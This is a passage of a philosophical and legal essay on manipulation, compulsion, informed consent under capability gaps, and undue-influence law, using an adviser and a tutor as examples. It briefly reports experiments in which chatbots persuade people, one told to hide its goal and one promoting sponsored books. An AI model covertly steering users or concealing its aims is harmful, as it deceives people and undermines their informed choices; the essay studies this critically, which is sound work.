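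There must be more to it than that, because every honest salesperson hopes that customers will reason their way to a purchase. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, and Sophie Gibert suggests that it is wrong when it infringes some independent right. These suggestions fit the adviser's case better than the others do. A shop assistant who handed over the same folder would wrong the client less, because the client would know that the assistant's job was to sell, whereas she relied on her adviser to choose pages that would help her decide. Likewise, the defence lawyer does nothing wrong, because the jury expects one-sided arguments from both lawyers and hears them both.

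### When steering becomes reliable

Manipulation can fail, but suppose the adviser's predictions improve until every client who gets the first folder buys the annuity. He might then seem to be compelling them, not just influencing them.

Joseph Raz distinguishes coercion, which interferes with a person's options, from manipulation, which distorts how she reaches decisions and forms preferences. By that standard the adviser does not coerce his clients, since they can still choose the fund on the same terms as before. Joel Feinberg ranks ways of getting people to act by how much force they involve, with compulsion at the top, then coercion, and manipulation and persuasion towards the bottom, above simple requests. The adviser became more reliable by predicting better, not by using more force, so his place on this scale has not changed. Whether reliability alone can amount to compulsion is closer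 to a question that philosophers discuss as part of free will.

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Harry Frankfurt attacked the principle that people are responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. He imagined that Black wants Jones to do something and can make him do it, for instance by controlling his brain. Black would rather not intervene, so he will do so only if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the action, but he seems just as responsible as if Black had not existed.

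Suppose Black watches 100 clients, half of whom would buy the annuity anyway. He makes the other half buy it too, so his steering power is 50 percentage points. None of the 100 could have avoided buying the annuity, but only 50 bought it because of him. Having no alternative is therefore different from having someone else cause your choice.

Critics ask how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the decision was already settled, and people who think responsibility requires that more than one outcome be possible will not agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones can still change his mind. Frankfurt's defenders have built more elaborate examples in response, and the dispute continues.

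### Responsible for a choice that someone else planned

In Frankfurt's story, nobody interferes with Jones. Derk Pereboom's four-case argument concerns people whose reasons for acting come from someone or something else. In each case a man named Plum kills someone for selfish reasons. He acts on his own desires, does not reject them on reflection and could have responded to some other reasons. The cases differ in how he came to reason selfishly:

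1. Neuroscientists act directly on his brain as he deliberates.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life.
3. His family and community trained him strictly when he was a child.
4. He grew up normally in a world where the past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens.

Pereboom thinks that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make him responsible. Pereboom concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either, and that nobody is responsible if our world is like the one in that case.

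*Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of reply. One kind, the hard-line reply, accepts that someone like Plum can be responsible even when others have manipulated him. Michael McKenna defends such a reply by starting from the fourth case, where it is not obvious that Plum lacks responsibility. If the differences between the cases don't matter, it is not obvious in the first case either. This reply is consistent, but it is hard to believe when other people are adjusting Plum's brain as he thinks.

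A soft-line reply is an attempt to find a difference that matters. According to the 2025 article, the difference in the first case is that direct manipulation prevents Plum from acting intentionally at all. Alfred Mele looks instead at the person's history. In an example that Gorin retells, a dean who wants a professor called Beth to work harder hires psychologists to brainwash her. They give her the values of a highly productive scholar and remove those that held her back. A colleague who had developed the same values over many years would now think and act much as Beth does. But Beth's new values did not come through her own ability to assess and revise what she cares about, and Mele thinks this can excuse her for acting on them.

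De Marco and Cyr, in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, discuss another pair of Mele's characters. Chuck enjoys killing people and helped make himself that way. Sally was kind until manipulators gave her values like his. Many people would hold Chuck, but not Sally, responsible for a murder. This may be because the change bypassed Sally's capacities or because other people caused it. The usual objection to the second explanation is that Sally would seem just as blameless if a natural force, such as a brain disease, had changed her in the same way.

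The adviser does much less to his client than the manipulators do to Beth or Sally. He leaves her values alone, and she judges the folder by them, so on Mele's view she has no excuse. The objection about natural forces also applies. If the same pages had reached her by chance, she would have reasoned the same way and bought the same annuity, and nobody would deny that the choice was hers. The adviser's planning affects what we can blame him for, but it doesn't by itself make her less responsible.

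In another of Mele's cases, a goddess who can predict everything creates a fertilised egg in a particular way because she knows that the person who develops from it will perform a certain act thirty years later. He has an ordinary childhood, thinks for himself and performs the act. Some people conclude that the goddess's perfectly reliable plan takes away his responsibility. But then it is hard to see why he would be responsible if an identical egg had formed by chance and led to an identical life. They may therefore have to conclude that determinism takes away responsibility too.

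### Three ways to be compelled without knowing it

We might call someone compelled because the outcome was guaranteed, because the influence bypassed her will, or because she had no alternative. Each of these can happen without her noticing, but some are closer than others to what steerers can now do.

Influence isn't compulsion just because it is certain to work. Someone who offers a hungry friend her favourite meal may be certain she will accept, but he doesn't force her to eat it. In experiments, known methods of steering are also far from certain to work, and even the AI coding agent didn't win over the analysts every time.

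An influence bypasses a person's will if their own judgement plays no part in producing the act or the values behind it. Black would bypass Jones's will if he took control of Jones's brain, and Jones might feel nothing unusual. Real influences of this kind seem to be weak when people don't notice them, as the experiments with altered photographs and riffled cards suggest.

Gradual changes to people's preferences may be a greater danger. The recommender system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist did something like what Plum's community did to Plum in Pereboom's third case. To tell whether the system bypassed Bob's will, we would need to know whether he could assess the new ideas as he came across them, and the mathematical model leaves this out. The experiments on persuasion don't show AI systems remaking anyone's values in this way. In the longest follow-up, most of the effect on people's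 opinions had faded.

John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* gives a clear example of someone who lacks an alternative without knowing it. People carry a sleeping man into a room with someone he longs to talk to, then lock the door. He wakes, is glad of the company and stays willingly, unaware that he cannot leave.

Steerers can already do this on a small scale by controlling the options. If all four products in the folder pay the adviser a commission, a client who buys any of them will pay him, however freely she chooses among them. But this form of compulsion is only partial, because she can still refuse to buy anything.

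Compulsion, as defined here, leaves a person no real possibility of acting otherwise. One test of whether the client had that possibility is whether a good reason not to buy would have stopped her. If a page about the annuity's fees would have changed her mind, she was able to refuse, and the adviser succeeded only because she never saw that page.

That ability is worth less to her the more he controls what she learns. If he could predict every reason that might change her mind and keep all of them from her, she would be in much the same position as Locke's man. Her will would be sound, but she would have no way to reach a different decision. The adviser doesn't have that much control while her sister can still phone her, but he would come much closer to it if he also screened her calls.

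## What informed consent requires and where a capability gap defeats it

An adviser who controls everything his client learns may also control whether she agrees to the arrangement. Suppose she had told him, years before the annuity came up, to choose her reading because he knew her so well. Her permission seems to change what he is entitled to do. Consent can turn a serious wrong into an ordinary service, as it does when a surgeon cuts someone open. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* describes consent as a waiver given in limited ways and particular contexts. But it is hard to say what the client has waived if she can't see how the adviser will choose.

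Consent is even harder to assess when the influence will change what the person wants. Suppose Nadia, a bookkeeper, hopes to open a bakery. A tutor offers her a month of daily lessons to help her find her ambition. He can predict which problems will absorb her and whose praise she will value, and he can turn most students towards whatever career he picks. He plans to make her want to be a mathematician, and a university pays him for each student who enrols. She signs up, and a month later she will probably be delighted with her new ambition.

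### Three conditions of consent

Faden and Beauchamp define informed consent as an autonomous authorisation. The person must act intentionally, understand what she is agreeing to, and be free of other people's control. Intention is either present or absent, but understanding and freedom from control come in degrees, and Faden and Beauchamp require a substantial amount of each, not perfection. A patient who lets a doctor go ahead because the doctor seems to be in charge has submitted without authorising anything. Faden and Beauchamp contrast autonomous authorisation with consent in an institutional sense, which is whatever satisfies the rules of a hospital or court, and can be a signature from a patient who understood nothing.

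Medicine puts the conditions into practice through disclosure, capacity and voluntariness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three legal standards for what a doctor must disclose: what doctors conventionally mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what this particular patient would find relevant given her values. Capacity is the ability to make the decision, and the level a patient needs can vary with the treatment. Voluntariness rules out threats and, more controversially, undue inducement, an offer so alluring that it clouds the person's judgement.

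### How a wide gap strains each condition

Nadia intends to take the lessons, but it is less clear what else she has authorised. Onora O'Neill, in *Some limits of informed consent*, argues that people consent to an action under a description, and that their consent does not automatically extend to other descriptions of the same action or to its consequences. After a scandal at Alder Hey, a British hospital, some parents said that they had agreed to the removal of tissue from their children's bodies but not to the removal of organs. O'Neill thinks this distinction was logically correct, even though organs are made of tissue. Nadia agreed to lessons that would help her find her ambition. The same lessons are a programme for turning her into a mathematician, and she did not agree to that. Likewise, the retired client who asked her adviser to choose her reading was not asking him to choose whatever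 would sell her an annuity.

A more detailed description would help, but the tutor would write it, so he could give Nadia forty accurate pages about his methods and leave out how many of his students abandon their old plans. A rule requiring him to disclose whatever a reasonable student would want to know forbids this, but she can't enforce the rule if she never learns of the omission. Adding pages can also make things worse, because people take in less of a long form.

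Even complete honesty might not give Nadia enough understanding. Philosophers call an experience transformative if it radically changes what a person knows or values, so that they can't grasp beforehand what it will be like. Some think a person's consent to such an experience is valid if they had a fair opportunity to understand it, or if they know they don't understand it and want to go ahead anyway. This seems right for Nadia if someone tells her plainly that she may stop wanting the bakery and can't judge in advance how that will feel. But accepting that she may change in ways nobody can foresee doesn't mean accepting a change that the tutor has already planned and kept to himself.

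Freedom from control is the hardest condition to meet, because the tutor can use his skill when he asks for her consent. He can make the offer on the day the bank refuses her a loan and show her the testimonials she will find most convincing. Medicine has milder versions of this problem. When a doctor asks her own patient to join her study, the patient may fear that his care will suffer if he refuses, and many people doubt that his consent is voluntary even if she has given him no reason to fear this.

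Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, proposes that a nudge undermines a patient's voluntary consent if and only if it cannot be justified to the patient. The tutor waited for the loan refusal because it would make Nadia easier to recruit, and he could hardly justify that to her. Kiener's test is a good way to judge what he did, but a poor one for Nadia to apply by herself, since someone who can talk her into a new career can probably also make a bad justification sound good.

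O'Neill thinks consent matters because it gives people reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced them. She therefore recommends giving patients a limited amount of accurate information and easy ways to ask for more or to withdraw. This suits a patient who has a rough idea of what to ask. It helps Nadia much less, because she doesn't know which questions matter and the tutor writes the answers. The encyclopedia also raises an objection to explaining consent only as protection against abuse: a doctor who finds that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should try to explain it again, even though the doctor has deceived nobody. The tutor models Nadia so well that he could work out exactly what she has misunderstood and correct it, so the gap defeats her consent only if he uses his advantage for something else.

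### Patients and children

Patients also know far less than the people who treat them. But a surgeon is an expert in surgery, not in getting a particular patient to agree, and the patient is usually still the better judge of what she wants from her life. This reason for leaving the decision to her weakens when the other party is an expert on her, as does the welfare objection to manipulation. Another reason, that nobody should be under another person's arbitrary control, becomes stronger.

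Nadia may seem more like a child. Parents and teachers often shape children's ambitions, and O'Neill lists the very young among those who can't give informed consent. Adults must justify what they do to a child in terms of the child's interests. *Contentment is not consent* discusses a similar case from the philosopher Tom Dougherty, in which a patient and a medic share no language. The patient can't give valid consent, so the medic must openly justify the treatment in terms of the patient's interests and not pretend that the patient agreed.

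The comparison with a child is limited. Children have few settled ambitions to lose, and the gap between them and their teachers usually narrows as they grow up. Nadia already has a plan, and she won't understand the tutor's methods any better after a month of lessons. She can also refuse. *Contentment is not consent* argues that an objection has force even when the person could not have given valid consent. A wide gap can therefore invalidate Nadia's agreement without giving the tutor any right to override her refusal.

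### Whether disclosure restores control

If secrecy defeats consent, telling people about the influence might restore it. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* with advance directives, documents that state how people want to be treated if they become too ill to decide. Participants filled in a hypothetical directive on which the researchers had already ticked the boxes for either comfort or prolonging life. Some learned about this before they chose, while others learned afterwards and then chose again on a form with nothing ticked. The percentages are averages over five treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes.

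| When people learned about the ticked boxes | Chose comfort when comfort was ticked | Chose comfort when prolonging life was ticked | Difference, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After this choice | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 |
| Before this choice | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 |
| After an earlier choice, then chose again | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 |

Disclosure may have weakened the effect but did not remove it. People who knew from the start still showed a difference of 8 points when they chose again on the blank form. They had no reason to treat the ticks as advice, because they knew that other participants had received the opposite version. These were hypothetical choices by highly educated people, but *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* found that ticked boxes also influenced the real directives of 132 seriously ill patients.

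The same thing seems to happen when money is at stake. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, gave 214 students €10 each and asked how much they would give to a climate fund. Most of them saw a button preset to €8, which raised contributions even when a message explained that its purpose was to encourage people to give more. The version published in 2018 found that telling people about the button's influence, its purpose or both made no significant difference. Each group in the student experiment had only about 43 people, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

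Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 results from 23 publications and found that people followed nudges somewhat more often when told about them. The difference was no longer significant in the few studies that also had a no-nudge control group. Because 88% of the results concerned default options, the analysis provides little evidence about influence through conversation.

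People may also not have taken in what the researchers told them. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, points out that in several studies about half of the participants or fewer could answer simple multiple-choice questions about the disclosure. The message can also be a nudge itself, and in one study it changed behaviour on its own, apparently more than the default did. Michaelsen found one study of defaults with real stakes in which disclosure reduced the effect. The share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50%.

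For AI systems, lawmakers have mostly required a label saying that AI is involved. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as paying college athletes. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Labelling them as AI-written changed that effect by 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points, although nearly everyone who saw the label believed it.

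Informed consent may require people to know the aim of the agent steering them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no disclosure, by 13.1 among those who saw an AI label, and by 6.3 among those who saw the label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal. The label alone probably failed because it told people nothing new, since at least 98% of every group knew they were talking to an AI system.

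The remaining 6.3 points do not show that the fuller disclosure partly failed. The chatbot argued with facts and evidence, and someone who knows its aim may still find some of its arguments good. A preticked box, by contrast, gives no reason to choose either option.

A weaker disclosure had less effect in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. When a chatbot had instructions to promote those titles, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. With a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5% did, a drop that could be due to chance. The disclosure may have had little effect because it didn't reveal how the chatbot would argue, or because people didn't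 mind reading a sponsored book. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

These results suggest that Nadia would gain little from learning that her tutor uses psychological techniques, and more from reading his actual plan and the terms of his contract with the university. In the experiments, though, the researchers wrote the disclosures and made sure they were true. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that a real campaign could misreport its purpose, and they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

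### Agreeing in advance to a kind of influence

Nadia can't approve each lesson in advance, but she could approve certain kinds of influence. She might let the tutor set her problems and introduce her to mathematicians, but forbid him to flatter her or belittle the bakery. Patients do something similar when they ask a doctor to spare them the details or decide for them. The encyclopedia describes such waivers as fairly easy to accept if the patient can cancel them at any time, but bioethicists usually disapprove of giving a doctor permission to do whatever seems best.

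*Advance research directives* considers separating the validity of consent from how much the person understood. This would make it easier for Nadia to agree in advance, but her protection would then depend mostly on the limits she set. A capable tutor can achieve a great deal within such limits, as the AI coding agent in the farming trial did with honest arguments. She would be safer if she also restricted what can follow from the lessons, for example by refusing to enrol anywhere until three months after they end.

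### Approving afterwards

The tutor may reply that Nadia will thank him. Her thanks would be good evidence that the month had benefited her if students who benefited were much more likely to approve than students who didn't. Suppose half of all students end up better off, by some standard that doesn't depend on their later opinions. An ordinary tutor has little influence over how students later judge the lessons, but Nadia's tutor can make almost anyone approve.

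| | Approve if better off | Approve if worse off | Chance that a student who approves is better off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary tutor | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Nadia's tutor | 98% | 95% | 51% |

If a student approves of the ordinary tutor, the chance that the student benefited rises from 50% to 80%. Approval of Nadia's tutor raises it by only one point, because nearly all his students approve whether or not they benefited. Five favourable facts mean little for the same reason when a speaker could have found them whatever the truth was. Regret is still informative, because only 2% of his students who are better off regret the month, compared with 5% of those who are worse off. A student who regrets it therefore has a 71% chance of being worse off.

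The shopping experiment gives a small example. Participants could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, and people whom the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely to keep it as people who had used an ordinary search page. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, but most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. Their willingness to keep the books could mean that the books were good or that the chatbot had made people like them.

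It would help if Nadia could tell whether her new ambition was really her own. *The impossibility of reliably determining the authenticity of desires* examines theories of what makes a desire authentic and concludes that nobody can reliably detect authenticity in practice, though it allows that other kinds of theory might do better. Comparing students would be more useful. If students randomly assigned to a tutor who favours law ended up just as delighted with law, the students' delight would not be evidence that either career suited them.

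### Asking what she would accept, or asking someone else

Another substitute is what Nadia would accept if she were fully informed. Doctors rely on something like this when a patient arrives unconscious and they can't reach her family. They presume she would agree because most people would and nothing suggests she is an exception. Nadia is awake and can answer for herself, so a guess about her answer can't replace it.

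It would also be unusually hard to guess what she would say if she were fully informed. She would have to know what it is like both to run a bakery for years and to do mathematics for years, and anyone who knew both would no longer be the person who has to decide. The tutor is probably the best available predictor of her answer, but he is paid for one particular answer. The encyclopedia mentions that algorithms may one day reliably predict that patients will be glad of a treatment they now refuse. If the treatment itself produces the gladness, even a perfectly accurate prediction may give nobody a reason to override the refusal.

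A proxy could decide for Nadia, as parents do for children, but parents can usually understand a school better than their child does, and no friend of Nadia's understands the tutor's methods much better than she does. A friend could still help by collecting the records of former students, which she has no time to do, and by judging them without having spent every day with the tutor. Courts value independent advice for similar reasons. Nadia should choose the friend before the lessons start, because the tutor could later influence her choice. The friend should be able to stop the lessons but not to impose them on her.

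### The right to leave

A right to withdraw has the advantage that Nadia can use it without understanding anything about the tutor's methods. Research participants have this right at any point in a study, and the encyclopedia suggests that people may be unable to sign it away, just as they can't sell themselves into slavery. But withdrawing can't undo everything. O'Neill points out that a patient can't have her appendix put back. Similarly, Nadia could leave in the third week and still find that she no longer cares about the bakery.

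The right also protects her only if she wants to use it, and the tutor can influence whether she does. It would be stronger if the lessons stopped after each week unless she chose to renew them after a few days without contact. People tend to stay with a default even when they know about it, so making stopping the default would help protect her. The break would also give passing enthusiasm time to fade. A few days may be too short, however, because the study that found that an AI system's effect on opinions had mostly faded did not check until several months later.

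### Why people can consent to experts

Critics could object that these standards would rule out most of medicine. Patients agree to anaesthesia without knowing how it works, and few people think their consent is worthless. This is a good objection to requiring people to understand an expert's methods. But they still need good grounds for relying on the expert, and for ordinary experts those grounds come mostly from sources the expert doesn't control.

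One is a record that other people can check. If a surgeon has done a type of operation 300 times without a death, the risk of death is probably below 1%, and a patient can use that figure without knowing any anatomy. Deaths are easy to count, and the surgeon can't change the count by being persuasive. The tutor's record consists mainly of satisfied students, whose opinions he may have influenced. Nadia would learn more from how many of them finished their degrees, what they owe, and what they had wanted to do before they met him. Even a good record can mislead if the expert is saving his influence for a bigger decision, like the would-be liar in Gorin's example.

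The expert's duties and interests matter too. Doctors owe their patients loyalty and can lose their licences, whereas the tutor earns money when Nadia enrols. According to the encyclopedia, the need for robust consent tends to grow when a practitioner has conflicting interests and little supervision. Rival experts help because a second surgeon can tell a patient that an operation is unnecessary. Nadia would need a rival whom the university doesn't pay and the tutor didn't recommend. Being able to leave limits the damage if the record, the duties and the rivals all prove worse than they looked.

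Nadia could validly agree to a month with a tutor whose methods she can't follow if she had these protections and knew that her ambitions might change. A wide capability gap threatens her consent when it lets the tutor manage the protections too, by compiling the record, suggesting who gives the second opinion or talking her out of leaving. The retired client had little protection. She had felt well looked after for fifteen years, her adviser earned commission, she had nobody else to ask, and she probably couldn't cancel the contract once the payments began.

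## How the law treats influence its target cannot detect

If the retired client came to regret her annuity and sued her adviser, she would be a poor witness. She could describe a friendly meeting, a folder of accurate pages and a weekend spent thinking. She noticed no pressure because she trusted him enough that he didn't need to apply any. Only the adviser knows how he chose the pages, and he has no reason to tell anyone.

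In 1807 the English judge Lord Eldon considered a woman's gift to a man who had been advising her. He said the question was how her intention was produced, not whether she knew what she was doing. Courts still ask how the intention was produced in cases of undue influence, the legal ground for undoing a transaction that someone obtained by abusing trust, dependence or dominance.

### A nun's gifts to her order

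The leading case began in 1868, when a priest introduced Miss Allcard, a wealthy 26-year-old, to an Anglican sisterhood in London. In *Allcard v Skinner*, Allen (2022) describes how she joined, promised poverty and obedience, and gave the mother superior large sums of money and railway stock that she had inherited from her father. The rules forbade her to seek advice outside the sisterhood without the superior's consent. She left in 1879 and sued in 1885 to recover her property.

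The trial judge ruled against her. The Spectator reported in 1887 that, according to the evidence, she was unusually intelligent, knew exactly what she had done, and had taken good advice, though not from a lawyer acting for her.

The Court of Appeal didn't find any pressure either, and the superior had not kept the money for herself. But the judges asked whether the superior could show that the gifts were free of her influence, and she could not. Nobody independent had told Miss Allcard that her vows had no legal force, or that she could not recover her property if she left. Lord Justice Lindley thought it impossible to say what she would have done if someone had. In a passage that the Court of Appeal later quoted in *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), he explained that courts had to go this far to protect people from influence in "circumstances which render proof of it impossible".

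Miss Allcard still lost, because she had waited about six years after leaving. CAUL's *Undue influence*, a chapter of an Australian textbook, quotes Lindley's finding that she knew all the facts and chose not to ask about her rights. Her solicitor had remarked in 1880 that the sum was too large to leave behind. Someone who never learns how she was influenced has a better excuse for delay but is also less likely to sue.

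### When the stronger party must explain

The House of Lords in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001) restated the rules while deciding eight appeals, most of them by wives who had used their homes as security for their husbands' debts. According to Lord Nicholls, a claimant can normally establish undue influence by proving two facts:

1. She trusted the other party to look after her financial affairs, or he had gained some other ascendancy over her.
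2. The transaction calls for an explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in such a relationship don't readily account for it.

The court then infers that the other party abused his influence, unless he produces satisfactory evidence to the contrary. In some relationships, such as those between solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the claimant doesn't have to prove the first fact, because courts always presume that one party had influence over the other. Courts don't make this presumption about husbands and wives.

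The second requirement keeps the rule within bounds. Without it, Lord Nicholls observed, courts would have to suspect every Christmas present from a child to a parent. Suppose that people make 1,000 transactions with someone they trust, and that 50 of these involve an abuse of trust:

| | Calls for an explanation | Looks ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abuse of trust | 30 | 20 |
| No abuse | 19 | 931 |

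With these invented numbers, 61% of the transactions that call for an explanation are abusive, and 2% of those that look ordinary are. A court can therefore reasonably demand an explanation for the first 49 and leave the other 951 alone. But it will miss the 20 abuses among those 951, and a steerer who can predict which transactions will look ordinary can make sure his abuse is one of the 20.

The retired client can easily prove that she trusted her adviser, but retired people often buy annuities, so hers may not call for an explanation. She could still win by proving that he put his commission before her interests, but she lacks the evidence.

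The rule is powerful where both facts are present. In *Hammond*, a retired teacher in poor health, Dennis Pritler, gave £297,005, almost 92% of his liquid assets, to Susan Osborn, a neighbour who had been looking after him. He died soon afterwards, and his cousin sued. The trial judge found that the gift was Pritler's own idea and that Osborn had not pressed him.

The Court of Appeal nevertheless set the gift aside. Osborn had to prove that Pritler gave the money after "full, free and informed thought". But nobody had told him how much he was giving, or that cashing in his investments would create a tax bill of nearly £50,000, more than all the cash he had left. Osborn's son, a former bank manager, had helped with the paperwork but told the court that he was acting for his mother.

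Judges explain the rule in two ways. Lord Nicholls treats the two facts as evidence that the stronger party behaved unfairly. In *Hammond*, the judges said that courts step in as a matter of public policy and that even blameless conduct would not have saved the gift. Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, a summary of a later case, gives the same explanation as *Hammond*. If the rule exists to detect abuse, an honest steerer's proof of good intentions should count heavily, but if it exists to protect independent decisions, he must show that the other person could decide without him.

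Protecting people in this way means undoing some gifts they may have sincerely wanted to make. Allen describes an Australian case in which a Hare Krishna follower gave her family home, worth $87,000, to the founders of a community. The founders had told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood their teaching about giving. The court found undue influence even though there was no sign that they had exploited her. Allen argues that judges still have no clear way to tell when religious influence, which is part of any religious life, becomes undue.

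### Advice from outside

The stronger party can sometimes rebut the presumption by showing that the other party did not depend on him. The Australian textbook describes a company that agreed to give its solicitor a share of its profits. The court upheld the agreement because the company knew more about commerce and finance than most solicitors and had not relied on him. Usually, though, the best evidence is that someone independent explained the transaction to the weaker party beforehand.

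In the *Etridge* cases, the bank needed such evidence even though it had not influenced anyone. It had no means of finding out whether a husband had misused his wife's trust. The House of Lords therefore told banks to take precautions whenever someone guarantees another person's debts for non-commercial reasons. The bank must write to the wife directly, ask her to choose a solicitor, send the solicitor details of her husband's debts and get written confirmation that the solicitor has advised her. The solicitor must meet her without her husband and explain in plain language that she could lose her home or go bankrupt, and that the decision is hers alone. If the bank skips these steps, courts treat it as if it knew about any undue influence.

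The solicitor does not have to find out whether the husband is manipulating his wife. Lord Nicholls thought solicitors were not equipped to do this, and that questioning every wife about her marriage would be intrusive, expensive and inconclusive. The solicitor also cannot normally stop her from signing. The solicitor's advice can correct a misunderstanding, but a wife may understand the risk and still sign because she cannot say no to her husband.

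Lawyers for the wives argued that even the explanations were often perfunctory, that the banks knew this, and that the system was a charade. Mrs Etridge's case gives this complaint some support. In 1988 she signed a document at a solicitor's office that made her home security for her husband's debts. The solicitor certified that he had explained it to her, but he had not. She lost because the trial judge found no undue influence and because the bank was entitled to believe the certificate.

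His firm admitted a breach of duty but had to pay her only £2, because the judge concluded from her evidence that she would have signed even after a full explanation. That may well be true, but someone completely under another person's influence would have signed too, so the finding doesn't show that she decided independently.

Hiring a separate solicitor for the wife would also often add significantly to the cost, so the House of Lords allowed her solicitor to act for her husband as well, unless this created a conflict. Even a solicitor with no ties to the other side may not know what to look for. He could explain every clause of the retired client's annuity without learning which products her adviser had left out of the folder.

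In 2025, the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* made it clearer when a bank must take precautions. The bank had lent a couple £384,000, knowing that £39,500 of it would pay off the man's own debts. The Court of Appeal had looked at the loan as a whole and treated it as joint borrowing, so the bank had not needed to take precautions. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that a bank must follow the *Etridge* steps if more than a trivial part of a non-commercial joint loan pays one borrower's debts. Banks can apply this test by reading the loan application, without judging the couple's relationship.

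### The American rule

Section 177 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, defines undue influence as "unfair persuasion" of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or whose relationship with the persuader justifies assuming that the persuader will not act against their welfare. LexPlug's summary of *Russo v. Miller*, a dispute over a land sale, says that the court formally adopted this definition.

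The second kind of relationship fits the retired client well. She had good reason to think her adviser would look after her, though he did not dominate her. But she would also have to show that his persuasion was unfair, and the definition does not require him to prove that it was fair. According to RVCC's *Real Assent*, an American textbook chapter, the pressure can be subtle and psychological. Courts look for signs such as an unfair bargain, a lack of independent advice and a person who was easy to persuade. Similar facts matter in England, but section 177 treats them as evidence of whether the persuasion was unfair and has no two-step test that shifts the burden.

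The contract may be with someone other than the persuader, such as the insurer that issues the annuity. Section 177 then protects that party if it acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the undue influence, and gave something of value or relied on the deal. An insurer that knew nothing about the folder could therefore enforce the contract.

American courts use presumptions of undue influence in disputes over wills, where the person who could best explain the choice is dead. Spivack (2010) argues that the doctrine fails to protect people's freedom to leave their property as they wish, and instead keeps inheritances within families or other relationships that fit social norms. Any rule that depends on what seems to need explaining carries this risk. For example, a judge who finds it natural to leave everything to a nephew but odd to leave it to a friend will question only the gift to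 the friend.

### A different meaning in research ethics

Researchers use the term "undue influence" for a different problem. The Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of principles for research on people, defines it as an excessive or improper reward, or some other improper overture, used to get someone to take part. The report distinguishes this from coercion, which involves a threat of harm. An ordinary payment can become undue influence if the person is especially vulnerable.

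The Common Rule, the US regulation that governs most federally funded research on people, requires researchers to seek consent in circumstances that minimise the possibility of coercion or undue influence. Review boards check this before a study begins and look for extra safeguards if participants may be vulnerable, for instance because they are prisoners or poor.

Suppose a researcher offers a man who is about to lose his home $10,000 to join a risky drug trial. The man has never met the researcher, and he understands the offer and why it tempts him. A review board may object to the payment, but a contract court would find no abuse of trust. Pritler, by contrast, received no reward for giving away his savings, and the court set his gift aside because of his relationship with Osborn.

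The meanings differ because a review board has to approve a study before anyone takes part, when it can see the payment but not each participant's relationships, whereas a court looks back at one transaction between particular people. The two meanings overlap when a doctor recruits her own patient, or when researchers use a close relative to control someone's choice, which the Belmont Report also counts as undue influence.

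Some critics doubt that large payments to trial participants are a problem separate from the trial's risks. They argue that a review board should reject a trial that is too dangerous, whatever it pays, and that if the risks are reasonable, it is hard to see why generous pay would wrong anyone. One answer is that money can lead people to overlook risks or hide a medical condition that makes the trial more dangerous for them.

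### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act bans certain systems instead of undoing the transactions they lead to. Article 5(1)(a) applies to companies that sell such a system and to those that use it. There are four things to prove:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
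3. As a result, people make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, whether to them or to others.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The technique need not be hidden or manipulative, so a chatbot that openly pressed ruinous loans on people in debt might break this rule.

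In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on these bans, though the guidelines do not bind courts. Under them, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on factors such as how severe it is, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. The Commission also recognises that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, even if nobody designed it to manipulate. Transparent persuasion that respects people's autonomy remains legal.

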